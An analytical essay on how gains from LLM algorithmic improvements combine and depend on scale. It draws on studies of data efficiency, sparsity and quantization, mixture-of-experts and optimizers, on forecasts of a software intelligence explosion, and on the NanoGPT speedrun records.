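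*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also shows how easily people assume that gains multiply. Training nanochat, a small open-source language model by Andrej Karpathy, to the level of GPT-2 cost about 600 times less than training GPT-2 had cost seven years earlier. The essay suggests that this reduction came from cheaper hardware (6x), learning algorithms (5x), optimizing the code for the hardware (2.5x), and data (8x). These factors multiply to exactly 600 only because the author chose them to fit the total. If algorithms and data combined as they did in the grid, together they would give about 13x instead of 40x, and the four factors would explain a cost reduction of only about 200x.

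The essay treats another kind of double counting more carefully. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and the share of their computing power it uses drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, a 1.5x improvement. Anyone who counts this as algorithmic progress and also multiplies by the full growth in chips has counted it twice.

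### Getting more from scarce data

Research on data efficiency, the factor by which a method cuts the training text needed, provides a cleaner grid. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) imagine a lab with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens. If the lab repeats the text too often or makes the model too large, the model overfits, meaning it learns the quirks of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

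The study tested two remedies: much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, and ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The best weight decay for large models was about 30 times the usual setting. The best achievable loss fell from 3.75 with the standard method to 3.43 with stronger weight decay, and to 3.17 with both remedies. The standard method would need 2.29 times as much data to match the first improvement and 5.17 times as much to match the second.

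Ensembling therefore added a factor of about 2.26. Because each gain was measured on top of the previous one, the gains multiply to 5.17x regardless of how much the methods overlap. Measuring the overlap would also require testing an ensemble of models trained with the usual weight decay.

All four results are available for a different pair, larger models and ensembling. The limits for unlimited model size and unlimited ensemble size are extrapolated from fitted curves.

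| Loss with strong weight decay | One model | Unlimited ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters per model | 3.57 | 3.27 |
| Unlimited parameters per model | 3.43 | 3.17 |

Enlarging the model lowers the loss by 0.14, and ensembling lowers it by 0.30. Doing both would bring the loss to 3.13 if the reductions added, but the measured loss is 3.17. Kim and colleagues also fitted curves relating loss to the amount of data. By those curves, the larger model is equivalent to having roughly 1.45x as much data, the ensemble to 2.3x, and the two together to 3.2x. The combination would be equivalent to 3.4x if the gains multiplied, so the interaction ratio is about 0.95. Repeating the experiment changed one set of extrapolated losses by up to 0.02, which is enough to account for the gap between 3.2x and 3.4x.

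That result required retuning. With the settings that were best for a single model, the ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would have reached only 3.34. Halving the weight decay and doubling the number of passes over the data brought it to 3.27, which raises the ensemble's gain from about 1.9x to 2.3x. Averaging many models apparently removes some of the overfitting that weight decay is meant to prevent, so each model can fit its data more closely. This suggests that ensembling and strong weight decay partly overlap, even though ensembling and model size hardly do.

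Similar methods helped when Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. Its average score on three math tests was 30.6 with standard settings, 34.5 with smaller batches, and 35.8 with smaller batches and repeated data. An ensemble of eight models scored 40.6, while a single model trained on all 73 billion available tokens scored 39.2. Weight decay did not help here, although it was very valuable when training from scratch.

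None of these figures is a compute-equivalent gain. An ensemble of eight models takes about eight times as much compute to train and run as one of its members. Distillation, which trains a single small model on the ensemble's output, preserved 83% of the improvement in a model that takes little compute to run, but the lab still has to train the ensemble first. A forecaster who multiplies a 5x gain in data efficiency by a 5x gain in compute efficiency gets 25x, which doesn't measure any particular quantity.

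### Sparsity and quantization

Two common ways to shrink a trained model are sparsity, which sets the least important parameters to zero, and quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. Their memory savings multiply exactly, because memory is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. Removing half the parameters saves 2x, going from 32 bits to 8 saves 4x, and both together save 8x. (This ignores the small cost of recording which parameters remain.)

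Sparsity and quantization both make a model worse. In *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization*, Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested whether the damage from using both equals the sum of the separate damages, as many developers assume. For language models they measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The perplexity of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was 5.12 originally, 6.31 after removing half the parameters, and 5.19 after a standard form of 8-bit quantization. If the two increases added, the combination would have a perplexity of 6.38, but the measured value was 6.94.

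That case is unusually bad. In tests of ten combinations of methods on each of four language models and one image model, the combined damage was larger than the sum of the damage from each method alone in 38 of 50 cases, usually by a small amount. The largest excesses came from combining 6-bit numbers with a stricter sparsity pattern.

Combining sparsity and quantization can do extra damage because their errors interact. A network repeatedly multiplies inputs by parameters. If quantization adds an error *e* to an input *x*, and the two methods together add an error *d* to a parameter *w*, the result is (*x* + *e*)(*w* + *d*) instead of *xw*. The difference is *xd* + *ew* + *ed*, and the last term exists only when both errors are present. Harma and colleagues find that this term is usually small. The way sparsity and quantization combine within the parameters contributes more, and both errors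 can grow as they pass through later layers.

The order of quantization and pruning also matters. Quantizing first can round two different parameters to the same value, and pruning may then delete the one that was originally larger. Llama 2's perplexity was 8.13 when quantization came first and 6.94 when pruning came first. The two orders also used different fine-tuning procedures, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

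Whether the damage counts as more than additive can depend on the units. For one combination in Llama 3, the measured perplexity was 13.64. Adding the separate increases in perplexity gives 13.41, which makes the damage look worse than additive, but adding the increases in *loss* gives a perplexity of 13.87, which makes it look better than additive. The 88% from the grid of recipes and corpora also depends on measuring performance in benchmark points.

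### Changes found by AI agents

In March 2026 Karpathy had an AI agent improve nanochat's training code by itself, using a system he called autoresearch. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a larger model, they made training 11% faster. Nanochat's *Leaderboard* measures how long a machine with eight H100 chips takes to train a model that beats GPT-2's score across 22 tests. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the changes cut that time from 2.02 hours to 1.80 and were "additive".

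If "additive" means that the changes are independent, the experiment doesn't show it. The agent tried each change on the current best version and kept it if it helped, so these gains were also measured in sequence. They show only that no change was completely redundant when the agent added it. The total gain of 1.12x averages about 0.6% per change.

With 700 attempts, a few changes may also have passed by luck. They can't all have been lucky, because together they made the larger model 11% faster. But the 20 changes were only tested on that model as a group, so some of them could be useless. A second round brought the time down to 1.65 hours, partly through changes to the architecture, so the first 20 changes had not used up the available gains.

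In a similar experiment, agents at the AI company Prime Intellect combined many changes to an optimizer to train a small model in as few steps as possible. The company then had them remove one component at a time and, in the most thorough round, retune some settings. This cut the record by about 20 steps, because some components had been doing harm. A change that helped when an agent added it can become harmful after later changes, and a search that only adds changes will leave it in place.

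Rainbow, the game-playing system whose six improvements Obando-Ceron and Castro later re-examined, is an older example of the same approach. In 2017 its developers tested it on 57 Atari games. After 7 million frames of play, it matched the final performance its predecessor, DQN, reached after 200 million. The developers also tested versions with each improvement removed in turn. The full system and these six versions cover only seven of the 64 possible combinations, so we can learn little from them about how most pairs of improvements combine.

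### Different bottlenecks and shared ones

The pairs of improvements with usable measurements don't fit very well with the idea that gains multiply when they relieve different bottlenecks and overlap when they relieve the same one.

| Pair | Same bottleneck? | How the gains combine |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and bits per parameter (memory only) | No | Multiply exactly |
| Model recipe and training data | No | Ratio of about 0.34 |
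| Model size and ensembling, with scarce data | Yes | Ratio of about 0.95 |
| QK-Norm and selective attention | Yes | Pair scores below QK-Norm alone |

Only the first and last of the four rows fit the guess. Increasing model size and ensembling both deal with a shortage of text, yet their gains come close to multiplying. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that may explain this. A single model tends to rely on one of several sufficient features, while separately trained models end up relying on different ones. Averaging several models would then provide a benefit that enlarging one does not.

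Training recipes and data both affect how quickly a small model learns the facts and patterns it needs to do well on the tests, so improving one can change how much the other can still help. They look like separate bottlenecks mainly because different people work on them. Finding out how two improvements combine requires training the system with both and with each one alone, unless the resource they save is calculated by multiplying the quantities they reduce, as memory is.

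Even in the first row, the gains multiply exactly only if performance is allowed to get worse. At a fixed level of performance, sparsity and quantization both use up the same tolerance for error. Suppose a developer can accept a perplexity of up to 6.5 from Llama 2. Removing half the parameters or using standard 8-bit quantization is acceptable alone, but doing both exceeds the limit, so the developer gets only the 4x from quantization instead of 8x. With MXFP8, another 8-bit format, the combination has a perplexity of 6.40, so the developer can get the 8x.

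## Experiments at different amounts of compute

The benefit of an algorithmic improvement can depend on training compute as well as on other improvements. If an improvement saves a larger fraction of compute in large training runs than in small ones, a lab's efficiency will keep rising as it buys chips for larger runs, even if it invents nothing else. A software intelligence explosion lacks this source of growth because hardware stays fixed.

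Suppose a new network design makes training 2x as efficient at today's compute budget, and this multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. After a thousandfold increase, the multiplier is 16x. A forecaster who sees the 16x gain might credit researchers with four doublings, although they produced only one. The other three came from the added compute and would not have happened with a fixed budget.

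Scaling laws describe how this can happen. A language model's loss has a floor, E, that no amount of compute can remove, and the rest falls roughly as a power of training compute:

L − E = A × C^(−α)

An improvement that lowers only the coefficient A saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, while one that raises the exponent α makes the curve steeper and saves a larger fraction as compute grows. To match a new method that uses compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(α_new/α_old). The gain is the ratio of these two amounts, so it grows as C^(α_new/α_old − 1).

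### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training Transformers and LSTMs at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They set the floor at 1.9 and fitted the formula to the best results at each amount of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4.

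The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4. The larger figure probably involves some extrapolation, since an LSTM would need about 10^18 operations to reach 4.4 and the largest LSTM run used about 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues then extend the curves much further, first to the compute levels of 2017, where the advantage is about 77x, and then to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023.

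| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | Curves extended from small models |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7x | Calculation from published formulas |
| Improvements assumed to be independent of scale | 2.6x | Small ablations and earlier studies |
| Total | 3,360x | Product of the three, before rounding |

The 3.7x comes from a change in how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. An influential 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and co-authors at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, whereas the later Chinchilla rule increases model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues assume the Chinchilla formula is right and calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's advice. Their equation gives almost no waste at 10^19 operations, a factor of 1.2 at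 10^20, 3.7 at the 2023 level and about 18 at 10^24. They acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers actually followed.

That uncertainty affects the breakdown more than the total. The extended curves show a 1,309x gap between LSTMs and Transformers that already balance size and data well. Gundlach and colleagues divide out the 3.7x gain from better balance to estimate the gain from a badly balanced early Transformer, then multiply it back in as a separate improvement. The 1,309x accounts for 88% of the total on a log scale.

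The total also multiplies groups of improvements that nobody has tested together. Most of the 2.6x comes from a 2x estimate for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took that estimate from other studies and never trained such a model. The rest is the 1.33x gain from newer Transformer components, which they measured at about 10^15 operations and apply to runs ten million times larger.

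They treat those components as independent of scale because the Transformer without them has an exponent of 0.089, close to 0.093. But taken literally, even this small difference implies that the 1.33x would roughly double by the 2023 level.

The difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents matters far more. If it were 25% smaller or larger, with the LSTM's loss at 10^16 operations left as measured, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. Letting that loss change too gives a range of 17x to 2.16 million, but this contradicts the results of the small runs. Poor tuning is a bigger risk than statistical error in the exponents, which is at most 0.001. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings for the larger LSTMs could make their curve steeper.

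Some of the progress counted in the 88% would have happened even if compute had never grown, because Transformers beat LSTMs in small runs too. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20x, or 4.3 doublings, compared with 11.7 doublings for the full 3,360x. More than a third of the doublings were therefore available without training anything larger.

### Progress depends on the reference model

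If efficiency gains grow with scale, a lab can appear to make rapid progress or none at all, depending on which older model it compares against. Suppose a lab trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and increases only the compute, by about fourfold a year, the growth rate for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year. Their advantage over a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at 2x if mixture-of-experts gains don't depend on scale.

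| Year | Gain over an LSTM (starting at 100x) | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100x | 2x |
| 2 | 163x | 2x |
| 3 | 266x | 2x |

Both columns are correct. An LSTM would need 266 times as much compute to match the third model. But the lab discovered nothing in those years, and the growth comes entirely from the LSTM's poor use of large amounts of compute.

This can badly distort an estimate of r, the returns to software research. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their own calculation that research effort triples each year. With that assumption, growth of 63% a year gives an r of about 0.44 (ln 1.63 / ln 3) for a lab with no new ideas. A forecast of what research will add on fixed hardware needs a comparison with the lab's own recent algorithms, at the compute the lab has.

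### Mixture-of-experts models

The 0% in that example depends on the gain from mixture-of-experts staying at 2x. Mixture-of-experts models split parts of the network into many "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues chose 2x as a rough upper limit based on earlier comparisons, but newer studies suggest that the gain is larger and grows with compute.

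Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to measure how much compute a dense model needs to match a mixture-of-experts one. The mixture-of-experts advantage grew as a power of the training budget, and it was larger when each token used a smaller fraction of the experts. At 10^22 operations, their formula predicted that a dense model would need more than 7 times as much compute to match a design that activates 3.1% of its experts.

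To check the prediction, the researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This supports the prediction at one scale, but the dense model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the ratio recommended by the Chinchilla rule. A larger dense model trained on fewer tokens might have reached the same loss with less compute.

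Mixture-of-experts models can lose their advantage in very small experiments. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), those with 20 million active parameters did worse than dense models when trained on 400 million tokens, the standard amount for that size, but better when trained on five times as much data. Those with 10 million active parameters also outperformed dense ones when trained on 20 times the usual data. A researcher who tested the idea only in small runs with the standard amount of data would have rejected it.

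James Tillman of Forethought cites an earlier study of models with many small experts, in which the gain was 20x at only 10^20 operations. That is nearly three times Tian and colleagues' estimate with a hundredth of the compute, so the 2x, 7x and 20x estimates can't all lie on one curve of gain against compute. The studies use different designs and dense baselines.

Theoretical work also suggests that gains could stop growing. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents as for dense models when it counts only the parameters that each token uses. The overhead of choosing among experts can determine the scale at which a mixture-of-experts model overtakes a dense one. Under those conditions, adding experts mainly changes the coefficient, so a gain could grow over the range that researchers have tested and level off later.

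Replacing 2x with 7x in Gundlach and colleagues' total would raise it from 3,360x to about 11,800x and leave only about 3% of the log gain for improvements that don't depend on scale. The calculation still assumes that the 7x multiplies with everything else.

### Optimizers whose advantage fades

Some gains shrink as compute grows. The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat the parameters in a layer as a matrix and account for how they relate. Their developers have often reported that these optimizers train models up to twice as fast as AdamW.

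Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that part of the reported advantage of newer optimizers over AdamW came from weak baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train twice as fast. After all the optimizers were carefully tuned, the best ones trained models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at about 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Curves fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the standard amount of data.

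The advantage of the matrix-based optimizers shrank as models got larger, but for a given model size, it grew as Wen and colleagues trained on more text. A function of compute alone, f(C), can't represent this, because two runs with the same compute can have different gains if one has a larger model and the other has more data.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the advantage fades because the larger models are trained with poor settings. A full search for good settings takes too much compute at those sizes, so researchers use rules to predict them from smaller runs. When Qiu and colleagues used rules they derived for each optimizer, an advantage of about 1.4x held from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it quickly vanished when they used incorrect rules.

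Very small errors can cause this. Qiu and colleagues point out that when the exponent is about 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute. Slightly bad settings could therefore hide the whole 1.4x. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW, so their result for Muon at that size is less certain.

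Later work hasn't settled whether an optimizer's gains change with scale. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found nearly identical exponents for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, with constant gains over AdamW of 1.55x for Muon and 2.01x for the modified version. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), Muon's gain shrank with scale, while that of a new optimizer, ADANA, grew to about 1.4x. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that simpler optimizers, which use only the direction of each adjustment, could beat AdamW in small models with large batches but lost that advantage at 720 million parameters.

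*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also cites a report that Muon matched AdamW at a much larger scale with 52% of the compute, a gain of 1.9x. Although the estimates disagree, most reported optimizer gains lie between 1.1x and 2x. All are far smaller than the growth that Gundlach and colleagues infer for the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

Some gains fade as compute grows, so a forecaster can't simply adjust every result from a small experiment upward for scale. Data filtering may be another example. Tillman cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was low but became less useful as compute grew, until using all the data worked best. The same effect would shrink the large gains from newer data sets in the grid of recipes and corpora at larger scales, since the grid's models were all small.

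### Finding improvements on fixed hardware

Scale can affect whether researchers discover an improvement at all. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to advances that need a lot of compute to show their value. The evidence is fairly weak, since the team tested only small models and classified improvements partly by whether they appeared only in the largest ones. But the concern is reasonable given the results of the small mixture-of-experts runs.

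Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though few runs were at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab can now use dozens or hundreds of top chips. That is small next to a full training run, but far more than most outside researchers have access to, and probably enough to reveal many of these gains.

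During a software intelligence explosion, a growing number of AI researchers would share the same chips, so each would have less compute for experiments. Tillman and Davidson discuss this problem in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). A lab could still run a few large experiments by giving up many small ones, but then it would test fewer ideas.

### A model in which software gains stall

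In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show how badly the usual assumption could fail. Most models multiply algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T to get capability, so better algorithms can always make up for a lack of chips. As an extreme alternative, they consider

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, as in the usual model. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 then adds nothing, because the lab doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. If the lab later gets ten times as much compute, capability rises a hundredfold, to a million, because the lab can now use the better algorithms too.

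This would also undermine a shortcut in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of r's effect on AI progress. They use scaling studies, which show how capability responds to more compute, and assume that it responds equally to better algorithms. In the example, once A is above T, a 1% increase in compute raises capability by about 2%, while a 1% improvement in algorithms has no effect. An estimate based on compute data would therefore suggest a strong feedback loop when the loop has already stopped.

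Nobody has shown that AI development follows this equation, and mixture-of-experts and Transformers both help over a wide range of scales. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the historical pattern, which is that labs expected their compute to grow and so looked for algorithms that work well in large runs. If compute stopped growing, labs would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the amount of compute they have, as academic researchers already do.

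### Evidence for or against an explosion

Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, August 2026) argues that scale dependence could count for or against a software intelligence explosion. For the case against, Tillman uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates to calculate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025 if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, compared with every seven or eight months as compute actually grew. For the same growth in research effort, a doubling time of 13 months instead of eight lowers r by almost 40%. Even the slower progress comes almost entirely from the Transformer.

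One argument for an intelligence explosion is that each level of compute may make a new set of algorithms possible. If so, past progress at 10^18 operations would be a poor guide to what researchers could find at 10^27 or 10^32. A lab with a very large amount of compute might have many unexplored algorithms left when it stopped adding chips. But the new set could also be small, so this argument mostly makes the forecast more uncertain. It raises the chance of an explosion only for someone who had thought one unlikely because of past rates of progress.

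Tillman suspects that the gain from reinforcement learning also depends on scale, since the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. But no one has measured that gain as a function of compute, as researchers have for pretraining, and the doubling times above cover only pretraining loss.

### Davidson's test

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson accepts that growing compute inflates estimates of r but argues that the effect is probably small, because AI companies likely compare their algorithms every few months. A new algorithm then gets credit for only a few months of growth in compute, whereas Tillman's comparison credits the Transformer with eight years of it.

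Davidson illustrates the bias with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a new one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the usual calculation gives a gain of 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3x. To remove the effect of the larger budget, he proposes a different comparison:

1. Train a model with the 2026 algorithms but only the 2025 amount of compute, 10^25 operations.
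2. Use the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms to find how much compute they would need to match it. In his example, this is 2.5 × 10^25.
3. Divide this by the compute that the 2026 algorithms used, which gives 2.5x.

The correction from 3.3x to 2.5x lowers r by 24%, because r depends on the number of doublings, which is 1.74 with the usual method and 1.32 with the test. The same reduction would lower Davidson and Houlden's median r from 1.2 to about 0.91, which is below the threshold for acceleration. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative.

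Measuring more often makes the inflation smaller. In the example, tripling the compute inflated the year's gain by a factor of 1.33. If the improvements had instead arrived in four equal batches, and the company had compared each batch with the previous quarter's algorithms, each would have benefited from only one quarter's growth in compute. The total inflation for the year would then be a factor of about 1.07, and an r of 1.2 would fall to about 1.1. So Davidson's conclusion holds if companies measure this often, which he presents as a guess.

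The correction may be quite different for estimates of r based on public records. A statistical estimate that covers many years and includes the largest models can be heavily inflated. But a record of the compute needed to reach one old target, such as GPT-2's loss, comes from smaller and smaller runs, so larger training budgets can't inflate it. Cunningham and colleagues cite such a record for GPT-2, a 700-fold reduction, which still amounts to about 2.5x a year.

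Davidson wants AI companies to publish the results of his test. The results would help, but they could overestimate or underestimate progress on fixed hardware. They could be too high because the test counts all of the 2026 algorithms, and some of those may exist only because the company could run larger experiments that year. They could be too low because the company chose those algorithms for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations. If its compute had stayed at 10^25, it would have looked for algorithms that work well at that scale, and the test leaves those out.

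## Records in which each improvement builds on the last

Davidson wants AI companies to compare their new algorithms with their own recent ones. Public speed contests already do something similar. Contestants modify the current best program and set a record if the new version reaches the same target faster on the same hardware. Each change has to help on top of all the earlier ones, so the remaining question is whether the gains shrink from one record to the next.

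### The NanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules and early records of the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model trains on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28, which corresponds to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. The target comes from Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters.

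Contestants may change almost anything about the model, the optimizer and the code, but not the stream of text. Because the final loss varies between runs, they must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target. The hardware is fixed, so halving the time halves the chip-hours, and each record is a compute-equivalent gain measured in chip time.

Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists every record since January 2025. Joining the two lists gives the whole sequence.

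| Stage | Time | Records | Total gain | Median cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to December 2024 | 45 min to 214 s | 16 | 12.6x | 10% |
| January 2025 | 214 to 176 s | 4 | 1.2x | 4.8% |
| May to October 2025 | 181 to 141 s | 20 | 1.3x | 1.0% |
| Next 21 records | 141 to 99 s | 21 | 1.4x | 1.3% |
| Next 29 records | 99 to 67.6 s | 29 | 1.5x | 0.8% |
| Last two records, 2026 | 67.6 to 6.7 s | 2 | 10x | 41% and 83% |

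(The clock jumps from 176 to 181 seconds because the organizers changed the timing rules and the software version.)

The typical gain fell by a factor of ten between 2024 and the middle of 2025, then stopped falling. Of the 70 records between 181 and 67.6 seconds, the smallest cut the time by 0.2% and only two cut it by more than 5%. The last 29 cut it by an average of 1.3% each, about the same as the first 20.

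Some of the early gains were large because the contest started from a 2019 design. The 2024 contestants added rotary encoding, QK-Norm and ReLU² (the activation function from *Primer*), all of which other researchers had already published. One record that combined QK-Norm and ReLU² with two other changes cut the time by 32%. Contestants could use up several years of published ideas in a few weeks, so part of the later decline in gains came from running out of them.

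There was still room to cut training time in 2026. The Chinese company Caiyun Technology set two speed records with methods it had presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and 2025, according to TMTPost's *彩云科技：AI团队两次刷新大模型训练速度世界纪录，相关代码已并入官方开源仓库*. The records cut the time by 3.1% and 3.7%, both among the four largest gains of their stage.

Those records brought the time down to 76 seconds by early September 2026. Speed grew at about 2x a year from October 2025 until then, slightly faster than the 1.8x a year between May and October 2025. So once the backlog was mostly gone, progress was slower than in 2024 but fairly steady.

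### Why gain per record is a rough measure

Records don't correspond one-to-one with ideas. The optimizer Muon led to three records. It cut the time by 21% when it first appeared, an improved version cut it by another 10%, and spreading Muon's extra work across the chips cut it by 14%. The 41% record of 2026, by contrast, combined at least six changes, including a new set of optimizer methods, a shallower network and more 8-bit arithmetic.

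Records can also only get so small, because contestants have to prove that an improvement is real and few would bother to submit a gain of 0.05%. Once the median gain reaches about 1%, it can't fall much further. If ideas kept getting worse after that, contestants would set fewer records. The pace hasn't dropped either, with about four records a month both before and after October 2025.

The record has stalled before. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts that it stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, after contestants had already applied a long list of optimizations. They then cut the time by a further 20% in three months, so the stall did not mean they had run out of improvements.

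### A sixfold gain from n-gram hints

In October 2026 Brunborg cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a 6.0x speedup. The other records since the start of 2025 had together produced a 5.4x speedup.

The method uses n-grams, which are sequences of *n* tokens. Earlier contestants had left the machine's CPUs mostly idle while the H100s trained the model. Brunborg uses the CPUs to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in a large body of text. After "If you prick us, do we not", for example, the table would list "bleed". The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

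The hints help because a language model learns little from text it has seen only a few times. The held-out text contains passages from works such as *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in the table's 37 billion tokens. On these passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for Brunborg's model. Most of the total gain, though, comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

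Extrapolating from the earlier records would not have predicted the drop from 67.6 to 6.7 seconds. The 70 records between 181 and 67.6 seconds cut the time by an average of 1.4% each. At that rate, reaching 6.7 seconds would have taken about 165 more records, or more than three years at four records a month. Two records did it within seven weeks, and they account for 70% of the total progress since May 2025, measured in doublings.

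The gains from n-gram methods also grew. An earlier contestant had cut the time by 5.3% with a "bigram hash embedding", which gives the model a learned entry for pairs of neighboring tokens. The 41% record included an n-gram table with 84.6 million rows, but it also included other changes, so it is impossible to know how much the table contributed. If n-gram methods simply overlapped, the hints, which came third, should have produced the smallest gain.

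Still, 6x overstates what a developer of large models could expect from hints. Three features of the contest favor them:

- The table draws on 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the 0.73 billion on which the October 2025 record holder trained its model. A frontier lab already trains on most of the good text it can get, so it has no similar reserve of unread text.
- The clock counts only elapsed time, so the work of the idle CPUs is free.
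- The target is an average over all tokens. If hints reduce the loss on a fifth of the tokens to 0.1, the loss on the rest can be as high as 4.1 and the average is still 3.28. The network inside such a system could be considerably worse than GPT-2 at anything the table doesn't cover.

Large models also memorize rare text better than small ones, which leaves less for a table to add, but they don't memorize all of it. Brunborg cites research showing that models answer questions less accurately when fewer training documents contain the relevant facts. Hints could therefore still help a large model with obscure facts and quotations while doing little for its reasoning. Measuring the gain at several model sizes and on tasks other than predicting web text would test this.

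### Tricks that later contestants dropped or reversed

The clearest signs of interaction are changes that reduced training time when they were added and again when they were later reversed. A language model uses one table to turn tokens into vectors and another to turn its output back into tokens, and developers can "tie" the two so that they share parameters. In November 2024, untying them cut the time by 10%. About a year later, tying them again and retuning some 8-bit settings cut it by 2.5%. Two records after that, contestants cut it by 2.4% by adding a new training objective and untying the tables two thirds of the way through training.

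Tying the tables again helped, so something that other contestants had added in the meantime, perhaps one of the many extra embedding tables, had made untying harmful. This goes beyond overlap, because if later improvements had only made untying redundant, tying the tables again would have made little difference.

Other parts were replaced even sooner. "Partitioned hyperconnections", a way of routing signals between layers, cut the time by 0.7%. Four records later, replacing them with a single saved activation cut it by another 0.8%. Contestants also removed an attention layer in December 2024, the first MLP layer (the part of a block that processes each token separately) in September 2025, and another attention layer two weeks later. As they improved the rest of the network, it needed fewer layers to reach the same loss.

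Improvements also made old settings outdated. Many models limit how extreme their output scores can get, and lowering that limit from 30 to 15 cut the time by 4.8% without adding a new component. Contestants repeatedly retuned batch sizes, learning rates and schedules. Gains from retuning are partly due to the earlier changes that made the old settings wrong, so the record list understates how much those changes contributed.

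Some improvements needed earlier ones. In November 2024 a contestant cut the time by 30% by switching to a form of attention that handles much longer stretches of text. Five days later another contestant cut it by a further 7% by starting with a short attention window and widening it during training, which helps much more once a long window is possible.

Measuring overlap would require the opposite experiment, adding late improvements to an early system. If hints sped up the original 45-minute program by their full 6x, it would finish in about seven and a half minutes. A much larger or smaller gain would show how much their effect depends on the other changes. *modded-nanogpt-remixed* (Srivastava, 2025) recombines the speedrun's components into stronger plain baselines, which would be good starting points for such tests.

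### Separating algorithms from faster code

Part of the speedup comes from code that does the same calculation faster on an H100, and the rest comes from learning more from each token. The number of training tokens gives a rough way to separate the two. Karpathy's run used 10 billion tokens and the October 2025 record used 0.73 billion, or 13.7 times fewer. The time fell by a factor of 19, so the new program processes tokens only about 1.4 times as fast. On a log scale, almost 90% of the gain up to that point came from learning more from each token.

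Faster code may have contributed more than that. Some of the algorithmic changes add work for each token, which better code had to offset before the program could run any faster. Others, such as dropping layers, reduce the work.

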